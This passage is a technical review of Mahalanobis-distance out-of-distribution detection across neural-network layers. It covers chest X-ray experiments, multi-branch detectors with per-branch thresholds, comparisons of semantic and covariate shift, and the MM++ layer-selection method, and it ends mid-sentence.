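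In the synthetic test, the network learned to distinguish scans with an enlarged heart from scans with a collapsed lung. The researchers then added a grey square or a white ring at a random position in the held-out scans, so the familiar and unfamiliar scans differ only in the added shape.

The other two tests use real differences between patients. In one, the network learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from scans without support devices, such as catheters, and the unfamiliar scans showed pacemakers. CheXpert's label for support devices was too coarse for this, so the researchers labelled half of the frontal scans by hand. In the other, the network learned the same task from men's scans only, and the unfamiliar scans were women's, again without devices. All three tests are covariate shifts, because the network's labels still apply to the unfamiliar scans.

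### Which depth detects what

The grey squares covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image, and larger squares were easier to detect. The last hidden layer detected them poorly, and earlier layers did better. For the white rings, AUROC peaked at a different depth. The researchers also fitted layer weights to each shape, as in the 2018 detector's weighted sum. Weights fitted to one shape gave worse results on the other.

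The table gives AUROC for the two tests with real differences.

| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Sex, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Unweighted sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
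| Best single module | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

On the ResNet18, module 51 was best for pacemakers and module 44 for sex. Both scored about 17 or 18 points higher than the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas found these modules by testing every module on the unfamiliar scans, so the figures in the last row are upper limits for a detector that uses one layer chosen in advance.

The last hidden layer did worse than the softmax in all four columns, which is strong evidence against using it. The evidence that different inputs need different layers is much clearer for the synthetic shapes than for the real scans, where modules 51 and 44 are only seven operations apart and both lie in the deeper half of the network. On the VGG16, the best modules for the two tests were even closer, at 40 and 43.

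### Why the score improves after a ReLU

AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. Anthony and Kamnitsas don't explain why, but the reason may involve the averaging over positions.

In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each feature map by a fixed number and adds another. Each map's average changes in the same way. Refitting the Mahalanobis score cancels such linear changes, as it does with standardized features, so the score should be the same after batch normalisation as after the convolution.

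A ReLU isn't linear, so it can change the score. Suppose a filter responds with $+1$ along the left edge of a grey square and with $-1$ along the right edge. The responses cancel in the average, which is then the same as for a scan without a square. A ReLU sets the negative responses to zero, so the average becomes positive and the square changes the feature vector.

### A separate detector for each branch

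If the best depth varies, a system could watch several depths at once. Anthony and Kamnitsas propose a multi-branch detector, which divides the network wherever it reduces the resolution of its feature maps. This gives four branches on both networks. The detector works as follows:

1. For each module $\ell$, fit the class means and covariances and compute the Mahalanobis score $M_\ell$ of every training scan.
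2. Record the mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $s_\ell$ of those scores.
3. For a new scan, standardize each module's score and add up the results within each branch $b$:

$$S_b(x)=\sum_{\ell\in b}\frac{M_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

4. Compare each $S_b$ with its own threshold, and flag the scan if any branch exceeds it.

Without standardization, the layer whose scores vary most would dominate the sum. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the squared distances of familiar inputs in a layer with $d$ features would have mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The standard deviation would be about 11 for a layer with 64 features and 32 for one with 512.

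For example, scan P scores 98 in the small layer and 512 in the large one, while scan Q scores 64 and 576. The raw sums are 610 and 640, so Q looks less familiar. But P is three standard deviations above the mean in the small layer and at the mean in the large one, while Q is at the mean in the small layer and only two standard deviations above it in the large one. The standardized sums are 3 and 2, so P now looks less familiar.

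The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes another chest X-ray detector that divides each layer's score by its number of channels, $d$, so that deep layers don't count for more. For Gaussian features this overcorrects, because the standard deviation of the divided score is $\sqrt{2/d}$. That is about 0.18 for 64 channels and 0.06 for 512, so the 64-channel layer has nearly three times the influence of the 512-channel layer.

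Most layers within one branch of a ResNet18 have the same number of channels, so dividing by that number would change little. Standardizing still evens out differences in the spread of layer scores that have other causes, such as heavy tails. Only the division by $s_\ell$ has this effect, because subtracting the means shifts every scan's branch score by the same constant.

With ReLU modules only, the best branch on the ResNet18 reached 76.2% for pacemakers and 71.8% for sex. On the VGG16, the best branch reached 76.2% for pacemakers and 76.4% for sex. These figures are within about one percentage point of the best single module, and choosing among four branches is easier than choosing among dozens of modules.

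On the ResNet18, the fourth branch was best for pacemakers and the third was best for sex. But when the researchers added the input perturbation from the 2018 detector, the third branch beat the fourth on sex by only 72.1% to 71.4%. On the VGG16, the deepest branch was best for both tests. For these two tests, then, one deep branch would have worked almost as well as two. Anthony and Kamnitsas say that detection of the synthetic squares peaked in a different branch on the VGG16, which is a better reason to keep several branches.

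### How well the combined detector works

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the whole system by using the ResNet18 trained on men's scans to detect pacemakers and women's scans, with the same four thresholds. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of familiar scans accepted and the share of unfamiliar scans flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Both | Sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
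| Unweighted sum without the last hidden layer | 67.64% | 64.63% | 70.37% |
| Sum with optimized weights | 68.14% | 64.89% | 70.90% |
| Four branches, ReLU modules only | 71.40% | 67.26% | 75.16% |

The four branches beat the optimized weighting by a little over three points. But the researchers found the four thresholds by a grid search on the same two kinds of unfamiliar scan, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Four thresholds can also fit the test data more closely than one. The unweighted sum was at a further disadvantage because it added raw distances instead of standardized ones. The experiment shows that suitable thresholds exist for these two tests, but not how to find them without unfamiliar data.

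Balanced accuracy also does not show the rate of false alarms. A detector scores 71.4% if it wrongly flags 5% of familiar scans and catches 47.8% of unfamiliar ones, or if it wrongly flags 28.6% and catches 71.4%.

### Several thresholds and their false alarms

A rule that flags a scan when any branch does so will raise more false alarms than each branch alone. If four independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of familiar scans, the share that at least one of them flags is

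$$1-(1-0.05)^4\approx18.5\%.$$

To keep the total at 5%, each detector may flag only $1-0.95^{1/4}\approx1.3\%$.

Branches of one network aren't independent, because they process the same scan and each builds on the one before. The total false-alarm rate could range from 5%, if all the branches raised false alarms on the same scans, to 20%, if no two ever did. A limit of 1.25% per branch keeps the total at or below 5%, but it's stricter than necessary when the false alarms overlap.

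One can control the total false alarm rate directly with held-out familiar scans, without any assumption about the overlap. One converts each branch's score to its rank among held-out scores, uses the most extreme of the four ranks as a single score, and sets the threshold for that score on a second set of held-out scans. This requires no unfamiliar data, so it also avoids the grid search.

Separate detectors aren't always better than a sum, because stricter thresholds catch fewer unfamiliar scans. Suppose four independent branch scores follow a standard normal distribution on familiar scans, and each method is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of those scans in total. The table shows the share of unfamiliar scans that each method catches.

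| Effect of the unfamiliar input | One affected branch alone | Any of four branches | Sum of four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one branch by 2 standard deviations | 64% | 43% | 26% |
| Raises all four by 1 standard deviation | 26% | 37% | 64% |

Separate detectors do better when the change shows up in only one branch, because the sum also includes noise from the other three. If the change shows up weakly in every branch, the sum does much better because it combines the evidence from all of them. The multi-branch design therefore relies on unfamiliar inputs affecting some depths far more than others.

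### Whether later medical studies agree

Other groups agree that relying on the last hidden layer is a mistake. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on microscope images of tumours, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. On near-OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score from the penultimate layer had an average AUROC of 78.61%, compared with 96.14% for the weighted sum over several layers.

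Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the second figure may mislead, because it depends heavily on the detector picking up covariate shifts, which are often prominent in these datasets. The weighted sum did much worse on one set of tumour images from the same scanner and hospital as the training data, which differed only in the type of tumour. It also had an advantage because its layer weights were fitted to validation data that included unfamiliar images.

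*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) studies networks that match images with text, and it uses a different kind of score. It reports that in these networks, too, the final layer wasn't the best for medical images, and that the middle layers did better for brain scans.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) comes closest to replicating the conflict between squares and rings. It fits weights for the four blocks of a ResNet, using one unfamiliar dataset at a time. Shallow blocks got more weight for some tumour images, intermediate blocks for the surgery videos and deeper blocks for ImageNet. Even SSB-Hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet network, led to different weights.

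Their own method, PRISM, needs no layer weights. It scales each layer's feature vector to length one, joins the vectors and keeps the 512 directions with the largest variance. The score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the joined vector outside them. The table compares average AUROC on the three medical tasks from OpenMIBOOD and on ImageNet.

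| Detector | Medical tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 83.51% | 89.83% |
| Mahalanobis++, penultimate layer | 84.09% | 89.88% |
| Weighted sum, tuned on unfamiliar data | 98.41% | 54.41% |
| PRISM | 94.86% | 89.96% |

The tuned sum is the best detector on the medical tasks but close to chance on ImageNet. PRISM comes within four points of it on the medical tasks without using any unfamiliar data. Most of PRISM's gain comes from using several layers, since its Mahalanobis part alone reaches 91.42%. These results support Anthony and Kamnitsas's warning about tuned weights, but they also suggest that one well-built score with one threshold can cover several depths.

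Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) report similar evidence in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*. They tested networks that outline brain tumours on 20 kinds of unfamiliar input, about 7,800 scans in total. A Mahalanobis score from the end of the network's encoder, the part that compresses the scan, had an overall AUROC of 79%. Averaging such scores over all convolutional layers raised it to 86%. The single-layer score did worst on scans of people with other diseases or none. Its AUROC there was 28%, which means it usually rated those scans as more familiar than the tumour scans.

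A third version, FRODO, averages each feature map to a single number before fitting a Gaussian to each layer. It reached 95% overall and 92% on the scans with other diseases or none. Part of its lead may come from having covariances that are much easier to estimate. Lambert and colleagues fitted all detectors to 200 scans, and the other two versions allowed feature vectors with up to 10,000 entries, while FRODO's vectors have only one entry per feature map.

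Using many layers doesn't guarantee good detection, however. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) used Mahalanobis scores from all the blocks of a skin-lesion classifier in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. AUROC was 99.98% for detecting photographs of faces, but only 58.21% for detecting images from a different collection of skin lesions. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on that collection.

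### What the choice of layer doesn't solve

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. Because they had earlier found that shallow layers detect such objects best, they used only the first branch of the multi-branch detector. That branch beat a single early module in all four combinations of network and dataset, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. This supports summing over a branch, but the study didn't retest the choice of depth or the four thresholds.

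The relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain score in all four combinations, by 7 to 20 points. It also did worse in OpenMIBOOD, with 63.88% against 78.61% on near-OOD inputs. Both results are consistent with the formula for the relative score, which for a tied covariance ignores every direction in which the class means agree. Medical datasets typically have two or three classes, so the score uses only one or two directions.

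The follow-up also tested whether the scores could identify wrong diagnoses. The largest softmax probability separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 62.0% to 66.3%, compared with 52.2% to 62.1% for the Mahalanobis score. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that the Mahalanobis score was weak at this task at every layer. They recommend using both scores in turn, which again lets false alarms accumulate.

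Even at the best layer, detection can depend on the colour of an object. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that a Mahalanobis detector for a network that classifies reddish skin lesions had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink marks than on black ones. They found a similar effect on chest X-rays with added squares covering 1% of the image. When the network was trained on normal scans, in which the heart is bright, changing the squares from bright to dark lowered AUROC by 6.31 points. After they darkened the hearts in the training scans, the detector did better on dark squares.

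Anthony and colleagues link this to the covariance. In the skin network, differences in ink colour tended to lie along directions with large variance, which the Mahalanobis score weights least. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between ink colours. But finding those directions required images of unfamiliar objects in known colours, so they used the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs.

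## Changed conditions versus new classes: early and late layers compared

The chest X-ray tests all used covariate shifts, and the best depth may be different for new classes. Experiments contradict both parts of the common rule of thumb that early layers detect covariate shift and late layers detect semantic novelty, although the rule works for noise and some changes of texture.

### Why depth might matter

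The filters in an image network's first layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture within a few pixels. Later layers combine these responses into patterns that help distinguish the classes. Noise changes the early features directly. A bicycle has much the same edges and colours as a car, so its early features may look ordinary, and the unusual combination would show up only in a later layer.

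Training also makes later layers insensitive to whatever doesn't help to separate the classes. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, describe this loss with entropy, a measure of information. Each layer's output is a fixed function of the previous layer's output, so entropy can't increase along the network:

$$H(x)\ge H(z_0)\ge H(z_1)\ge\dots$$

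If two inputs differ only in something that one layer discards, no later layer can distinguish them.

This explains how late layers can miss a covariate shift, but not why early layers would miss a new class. A late layer's output can be computed from an early layer's full output, so the early layer contains all the information about new classes that the late one does. If early layers detect new classes poorly, either a Gaussian distance can't extract that information or averaging over positions has removed it.

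Postels and colleagues also tested whether late layers miss unfamiliar inputs because they have lost information. They added a second network that reconstructed the input from a hidden layer, which forced that layer to keep more detail. The more weight they gave to the reconstruction, the better that layer detected unfamiliar images. Detection improved even at weights too low to noticeably reduce classification accuracy.

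*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic and covariate shift by splitting an image into low frequencies, which hold the coarse content, and high frequencies, which hold the fine detail. Semantic shift is a change in the coarse content, and covariate shift is a change in the detail that accompanies a given content. Noise fits this definition of covariate shift well, but darkness doesn't, because a photograph taken at night has different low frequencies even though its labels stay the same.

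### DomainNet: new classes, new styles and both

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) separated the two shifts with DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes. Photographs of the other 172 classes differ from the training data in content, sketches of the first 173 differ in style, and sketches of the other 172 differ in both. They also used infographics and quick line drawings as two more styles.

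Their Mahalanobis score sums the distances from all layers with equal weights and uses an input perturbation tuned only on familiar data. They compared it with the softmax, ODIN tuned in the same way, and their own method, DeConf-C. DeConf-C trains a classifier whose class scores are cosine similarities divided by a learned, input-dependent number, and uses the largest similarity for detection. The table gives AUROC.

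| Unfamiliar images | New class | New style | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis, all layers | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | yes | no | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches | no | yes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches | yes | yes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Infographics | no | yes | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Infographics | yes | yes | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
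| Line drawings | no | yes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Line drawings | yes | yes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

The Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax on six of the seven sets and was close to chance on photographs of new classes. It was nearly perfect only on random noise, with AUROCs of 99.8% and 99.9%.

It also hardly responded to new classes when the style was already new. Replacing familiar classes with new ones changed its AUROC by +0.9 points on sketches, −0.6 on infographics and −1.3 on line drawings. The same change raised the softmax's AUROC by 6.3, 2.5 and 1.7 points.

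Even the style changes would often have gone undetected. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, the Mahalanobis score flagged only 3.4% of line drawings of familiar classes, a smaller share than the 5% of familiar photographs it flagged. The drawings usually scored higher than a random photograph, but rarely as high as the most unusual ones.

The experiment shows that adding early layers doesn't guarantee that a method will detect a new style. It doesn't show which layers failed, because Hsu and colleagues report only the sum over layers. They also add raw distances, so the late layers, which have the most features in a ResNet, probably dominate that sum.

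### Younger faces, later reviews and brighter X-rays

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, report the last hidden layer and an equally weighted sum over all layers separately. They studied three gradual covariate shifts:

- A ResNet18 learned to classify gender from faces of 26-year-olds, and the unfamiliar faces were younger.
- A four-layer Transformer learned to classify book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative, and the unfamiliar reviews came from later years.
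- Another ResNet18 learned to classify sex from hand X-rays, and the researchers then multiplied the brightness by different factors.

The table gives AUROC at two points along each shift.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, age 15–16 | 69.4% | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| Faces, age 1 | 80.7% | 51.2% | 65.8% |
| Reviews from 2010 | 48.1% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
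| Reviews from 2014 | 38.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| X-rays, brightness × 0.4 | 55.7% | 79.5% | 77.8% |
| X-rays, brightness × 1.6 | 58.5% | 76.9% | 88.4% |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the sum over layers beat the last hidden layer by about six points on faces and five on X-rays, but was 0.4 points worse on reviews. The gain on X-rays came almost entirely from brighter images. On darker ones, the two scores were nearly equal.

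The face results show how a late layer can miss a large change. Park, Hong and colleagues plotted the feature vectors along their main directions and found that the vectors of younger faces moved into the space between the two classes. Many still overlapped with those of familiar faces, so their distance to the nearest class stayed small. The softmax detected the younger faces better because the network became less confident near the class boundary.

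On the reviews, the last hidden layer did as well as the sum, although the shift left the labels unchanged. Later reviews were shorter, and a larger share of their words mattered for the sentiment. Their feature vectors moved away from both classes and from the boundary between them, so the network became more confident and the softmax's AUROC fell below 50%. A late layer can detect this kind of shift because it changes the features that the classifier uses.

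This is weak evidence about text networks, because we can't tell from the sum what each of the four layers contributed. The explanation based on edges and textures doesn't apply to text either. The nearest counterpart would be individual words and their immediate context, and a change in vocabulary can affect these as well as the final prediction.

Park, Hong and colleagues then trained the networks with added loss terms that push the class means apart and encourage the features to vary without being correlated. For faces of one-year-olds, the last hidden layer's AUROC rose from 51.2% to 90.3%, almost as high as the 91.5% for the sum over layers in the same network. Gender accuracy hardly changed, at 94.1% compared with 94.6%. The last hidden layer's weakness on faces was therefore due to the usual training, not to its depth.

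### Scores from single layers

Postels and colleagues scored several layers of a ResNet18 separately. They reduced the features with PCA and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class, which is more flexible than one tied Gaussian. The last layer in their table has ten outputs, one per class, so the comparison includes the class scores but not the penultimate layer. The results are AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

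| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| SVHN | Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| SVHN | Rotated by 90° | 61.5% | 64.6% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 4.2% | 2.9% | 9.1% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 79.0% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.1% |
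| CIFAR-10 | Rotated by 90° | 55.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped vertically | 51.9% | 51.3% | 53.7% | 71.4% |

Noise follows the rule on both networks. So does STL10, which the middle layers detected best. STL10 is a photograph collection that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so it differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in the source of the images.

Rotated and flipped images do not follow the rule. They are covariate shifts, since their classes are unchanged, yet only the last layer detected them well. Postels and colleagues explain that the early layers of a convolutional network represent local detail, which may change little when the whole image is transformed. An upright and a rotated truck have similar edges and colours, but the later layers have learned to recognise trucks the right way up.

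Results from a network without convolutions support this explanation. Each unit in the network's first layer receives the whole image, so it can respond to the arrangement of the parts. After the network was trained on handwritten digits, its first layer detected rotated digits with an AUROC of 97.8%, compared with 93.5% for its tenth layer.

New classes give mixed results. The network trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs best at layer 1, which contradicts the rule, but those photographs also look very different from house numbers. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 instead, house numbers scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs at the early layers nearly every time.

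This asymmetry could arise because one dataset is more varied than the other. Suppose two datasets have ten uncorrelated Gaussian features with the same means, but a standard deviation of 1 in the first dataset and 2 in the second. A detector fitted to the first will place inputs from the second farther from the mean than inputs from the first about 98% of the time, which is an AUROC of 98%. Fitting it to the second instead lowers the AUROC to about 2%, because the inputs it should flag now usually lie closer to the mean. Images of house numbers are plainer than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, so their early features may similarly lie well inside CIFAR-10's range.

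### Artefacts in shrunken test images

How a test set is prepared can also favour early layers. LSUN and TinyImageNet, which are used as unfamiliar data for networks trained on CIFAR, each come in two versions. One crops a small piece from each photograph, and the other shrinks the whole photograph to the same size.

Shrinking an image can create sharp detail that an ordinary small photograph wouldn't have. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, keeping only every third pixel gives a row that still alternates. Averaging each group of three pixels would instead give two shades of grey. Filters in early layers respond to such sharp contrasts whatever the picture shows.

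Hsu and colleagues tested cropped and shrunken images on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. On LSUN, their Mahalanobis sum reached an AUROC of 81.2% for cropped images and 96.6% for shrunken ones, and the share of scenes it detected at the usual threshold rose from 31.6% to 82.6%. The softmax AUROC was 78.6% for cropped images and 78.2% for shrunken ones. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis sum rose from 92.4% to 96.4%, while that of the softmax fell slightly.

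A crop also shows less of the scene, so artefacts may not explain the whole difference. But if image content were the main reason, the softmax would probably have changed more than it did. The same doubt applies to the 2018 block-by-block plot, where early blocks did well on TinyImageNet and LSUN, because Hsu and colleagues list the 2018 results for these two datasets under the shrunken versions.

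### New classes that come with a new style

Most tests for new classes take them from another dataset, so the conditions can change along with the classes, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes. A layer that does well on such a test may be responding only to the change in style.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reduces this problem by comparing groups of images at similar visual distances from the training data. Some groups contain ImageNet-R images, which show familiar classes in forms such as paintings and cartoons, and the others contain images of new classes. At similar distances, the detectors it tested were clearly better at flagging the ImageNet-R images than the images of new classes.

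One of these detectors was ViM, which uses the last hidden layer and the class scores. In a further test, images of known classes underwent a modest covariate shift that changed neither their labels nor the network's predictions. ViM then rated them as more familiar than only 61.6% of the images of new classes. Late features can therefore be quite sensitive to appearance, and a detector that uses them may flag harmless changes along with new classes.

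*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted subsets of ImageNet-21k by the size of their semantic shift (new classes) and covariate shift (new style). For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, and they did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. On DomainNet, by contrast, the softmax and DeConf-C detectors did best when both class and style were new. Whether a new style helps or hinders the detection of new classes therefore depends on the data, and we can't tell which layer responds to which shift by comparing two datasets that differ in both.

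### How averaging hides small objects

Averaging each feature map over all positions also affects the comparison between layers. Suppose an early map has 32 by 32 positions, and its average has a standard deviation of 0.25 across familiar images. An unfamiliar object covers 8 by 8 positions and raises the activation there by 2. The average rises by only $2\cdot64/1024=0.125$, or half a standard deviation, which adds 0.25 to the squared distance if the feature is uncorrelated with the others.

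A lighting change that raises the activation by 0.5 everywhere moves the average by two standard deviations and adds 4 to the squared distance. This is sixteen times the new object's contribution, even though the lighting change is weaker locally, because it covers the whole image. An early layer can therefore seem to detect only changes in overall appearance, even when its activation map before averaging also contains clear evidence of a new object.

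Features at later layers are averaged too, but each position there draws on a larger part of the image, so a small object can influence more of the map. This may be one reason pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deeper half of the chest X-ray networks. However, patients of an unseen sex were also easiest to detect there, and a patient's sex affects much more of the scan than a pacemaker does.

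### New classes in corrupted images

Bad weather or a dirty lens affects images of familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same corruption, such as noise or blur, to both kinds of image and tests how well detectors identify the unfamiliar ones. A detector should not flag an image because of a harmless covariate shift alone. The paper tests an ImageNet network (RegNetY-16GF) and a CIFAR-100 network (WideResNet-40-2) with 15 corruptions at high severity. The table gives AUROC averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

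| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 61.6% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 86.9% | 36.4% | 86.4% | 61.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5% | 62.0% | 75.5% | 63.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 77.7% |

Using several layers improved the Mahalanobis score by 16 points on clean CIFAR-100 images but by only two on corrupted ones. On corrupted ImageNet images, both versions rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones more often than not. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the corrupted features and the statistics from clean training data. A mismatch that only made the score uninformative would give an AUROC near 50%, so to lower it to 26%, the corruptions must have moved familiar photographs farther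 from the training features than unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis++ performed much better on ImageNet, so changes in the length of the feature vectors may be part of the cause.

DART, the paper's own method, doesn't use the training data's means or covariance. In each layer it keeps one average feature vector for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar inputs, and updates both as new images arrive. If $d_I$ and $d_O$ are an image's Euclidean distances to the two averages, its score is

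$$\frac{d_I}{d_I+d_O},$$

averaged over the chosen layers. (The paper uses one minus this value, which is high for familiar inputs.) For the first batch, the softmax divides the images into two groups. After that, DART divides each batch by its own scores, removes outliers and moves each average a little towards its group's new mean. Every few batches it uses the softmax to check whether it has confused the two groups.

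The most useful depth for this score depended on the corruption. With LSUN as the unfamiliar data, noise mainly reduced its separation from CIFAR-100 in late layers, while blur reduced it in early ones. So a late layer is not always the safest choice for finding new classes. Single-layer versions of DART beat the full method under some corruptions but failed badly under others.

DART's advantage depends on receiving familiar and unfamiliar images in batches, and in the main experiments half of each batch was unfamiliar. Lee, Yang and colleagues say it also works when only 1% of images are unfamiliar, if the two averages are stable early on. When they mixed five unfamiliar datasets in one stream, AUROC fell to 68.1%. A detector that must judge a single image with no recent ones for comparison can't use the method.

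### Whether to flag a harmless change

The right response to a covariate shift depends on what the alarm is for. Park, Hong and colleagues give the example of an X-ray classifier that detects images of unusual brightness so that staff can adjust the machine. That alarm is useful even if every diagnosis is still correct. But if the system instead withholds its diagnosis when the alarm goes off, it discards correct answers, as with the car at night.

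Early layers are better suited to detecting changed conditions. Postels and colleagues added gradually stronger noise to images of house numbers and found that early-layer scores flagged the images at lower noise levels. Late-layer scores behaved more like the uncertainty of an ensemble, which is meant to rise as the predictions get worse. A system could use an early-layer score to monitor its camera and a late-layer score to decide when to abstain, with a separate threshold for each.

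The Mahalanobis distance is only a rough guide to whether a prediction will be wrong. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured the distance's rank correlation with the network's loss on each input. The loss is high when the network gives the true answer a low probability. The correlation was 0.39 for a vision transformer on ImageNet and 0.49 for a face-analysis network. For a text network trained on Amazon reviews, it was between 0.09 and 0.27 when the unfamiliar reviews came from three other websites. With correlations this low, many inputs with large distances must still have got good predictions.

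TrustMix reduces the network's influence gradually instead of accepting or rejecting each input. In its general form, it mixes the network's prediction $p_f$ with a cautious fallback $p_0$:

$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

The trust $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the distance grows. The method uses held-out familiar data to learn how quickly to lower it, so it needs no unfamiliar examples. For classification, it applies the mixing to the class scores before the softmax.

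On severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29% to 19%. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant regardless of distance, reduced it to about 23%, and Ziomek and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods. Gradual mixing suits covariate shift, where the network's answer may still be right. For a new class, it can only make the network less confident, because the probabilities still add up to one over the familiar classes. A system that may receive inputs from new classes therefore also needs a threshold beyond which it gives no label.

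## MM++: one Gaussian fitted to several layers at once

MM++ (Multilayer Mahalanobis++) combines the three choices that the earlier studies examined separately. Hossain and colleagues scale the feature vectors of two layers to length one, so that irregular lengths can't distort the fit, and join them end to end. They fit class means and a tied covariance to the joined vectors, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean as the score. The method needs only one threshold, whereas Anthony and Kamnitsas set a separate one for each branch. It uses no OOD data and doesn't change the network.

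### Choosing a layer by entropy

One of the two layers is always the penultimate layer. To pick the other, Hossain and colleagues measure how evenly the variance within classes spreads over the directions of each layer. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ be the eigenvalues of the shrunk tied covariance in layer $\ell$, which has $D_\ell$ features, and let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of their sum. The entropy, the entropy density and the drop from the previous layer are

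$$H_\ell=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \eta_\ell=\frac{H_\ell}{D_\ell},\qquad \Delta_\ell=\eta_{\ell-1}-\eta_\ell .$$

For example, a layer with four features and eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 has shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

$$H=\tfrac12\ln2+\tfrac14\ln4+2\cdot\tfrac18\ln8\approx1.21,$$

so its density is $1.21/4\approx0.30$. If the next layer has eigenvalues 17, 1, 1 and 1, one direction holds 85% of the variance. The entropy is then about 0.59 and the density 0.15, so the drop is about 0.16. MM++ picks the layer with the largest drop and ignores layers where the density rises.

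The reasoning is that a sharp drop marks where the network discards variation that doesn't help distinguish the classes. Unfamiliar inputs lack the structure of the classes, so the network may fail to compress them into the same few directions. This is plausible, but Hossain and colleagues don't compare the rule with a fixed or randomly chosen layer.

The rule also has a flaw on networks whose layers differ in width. The entropy of $D$ eigenvalues can't exceed $\ln D$, which grows much more slowly than $D$, so the density falls in wider layers even when the variance is just as evenly spread. With perfectly even variances, a layer with 96 features has a density of $\ln96/96\approx0.048$, and one with 192 features has $\ln192/192\approx0.027$. Swin-T, a transformer whose width doubles from stage to stage, is therefore likely to show drops in density wherever it widens. Dividing the entropy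 by $\ln D_\ell$ instead of $D_\ell$ would remove this effect. Most vision transformers keep the same width throughout, so they don't have this problem.

### What a sum of layer scores misses

Suppose each of two layers has one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar inputs, and the correlation between the two features is 0.9. An input with the values $(1,-1)$ is only one standard deviation from the mean in each layer, so the sum of the two layer scores is $1+1=2$. About a third of familiar inputs have a larger sum.

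The joint score uses the correlation as well:

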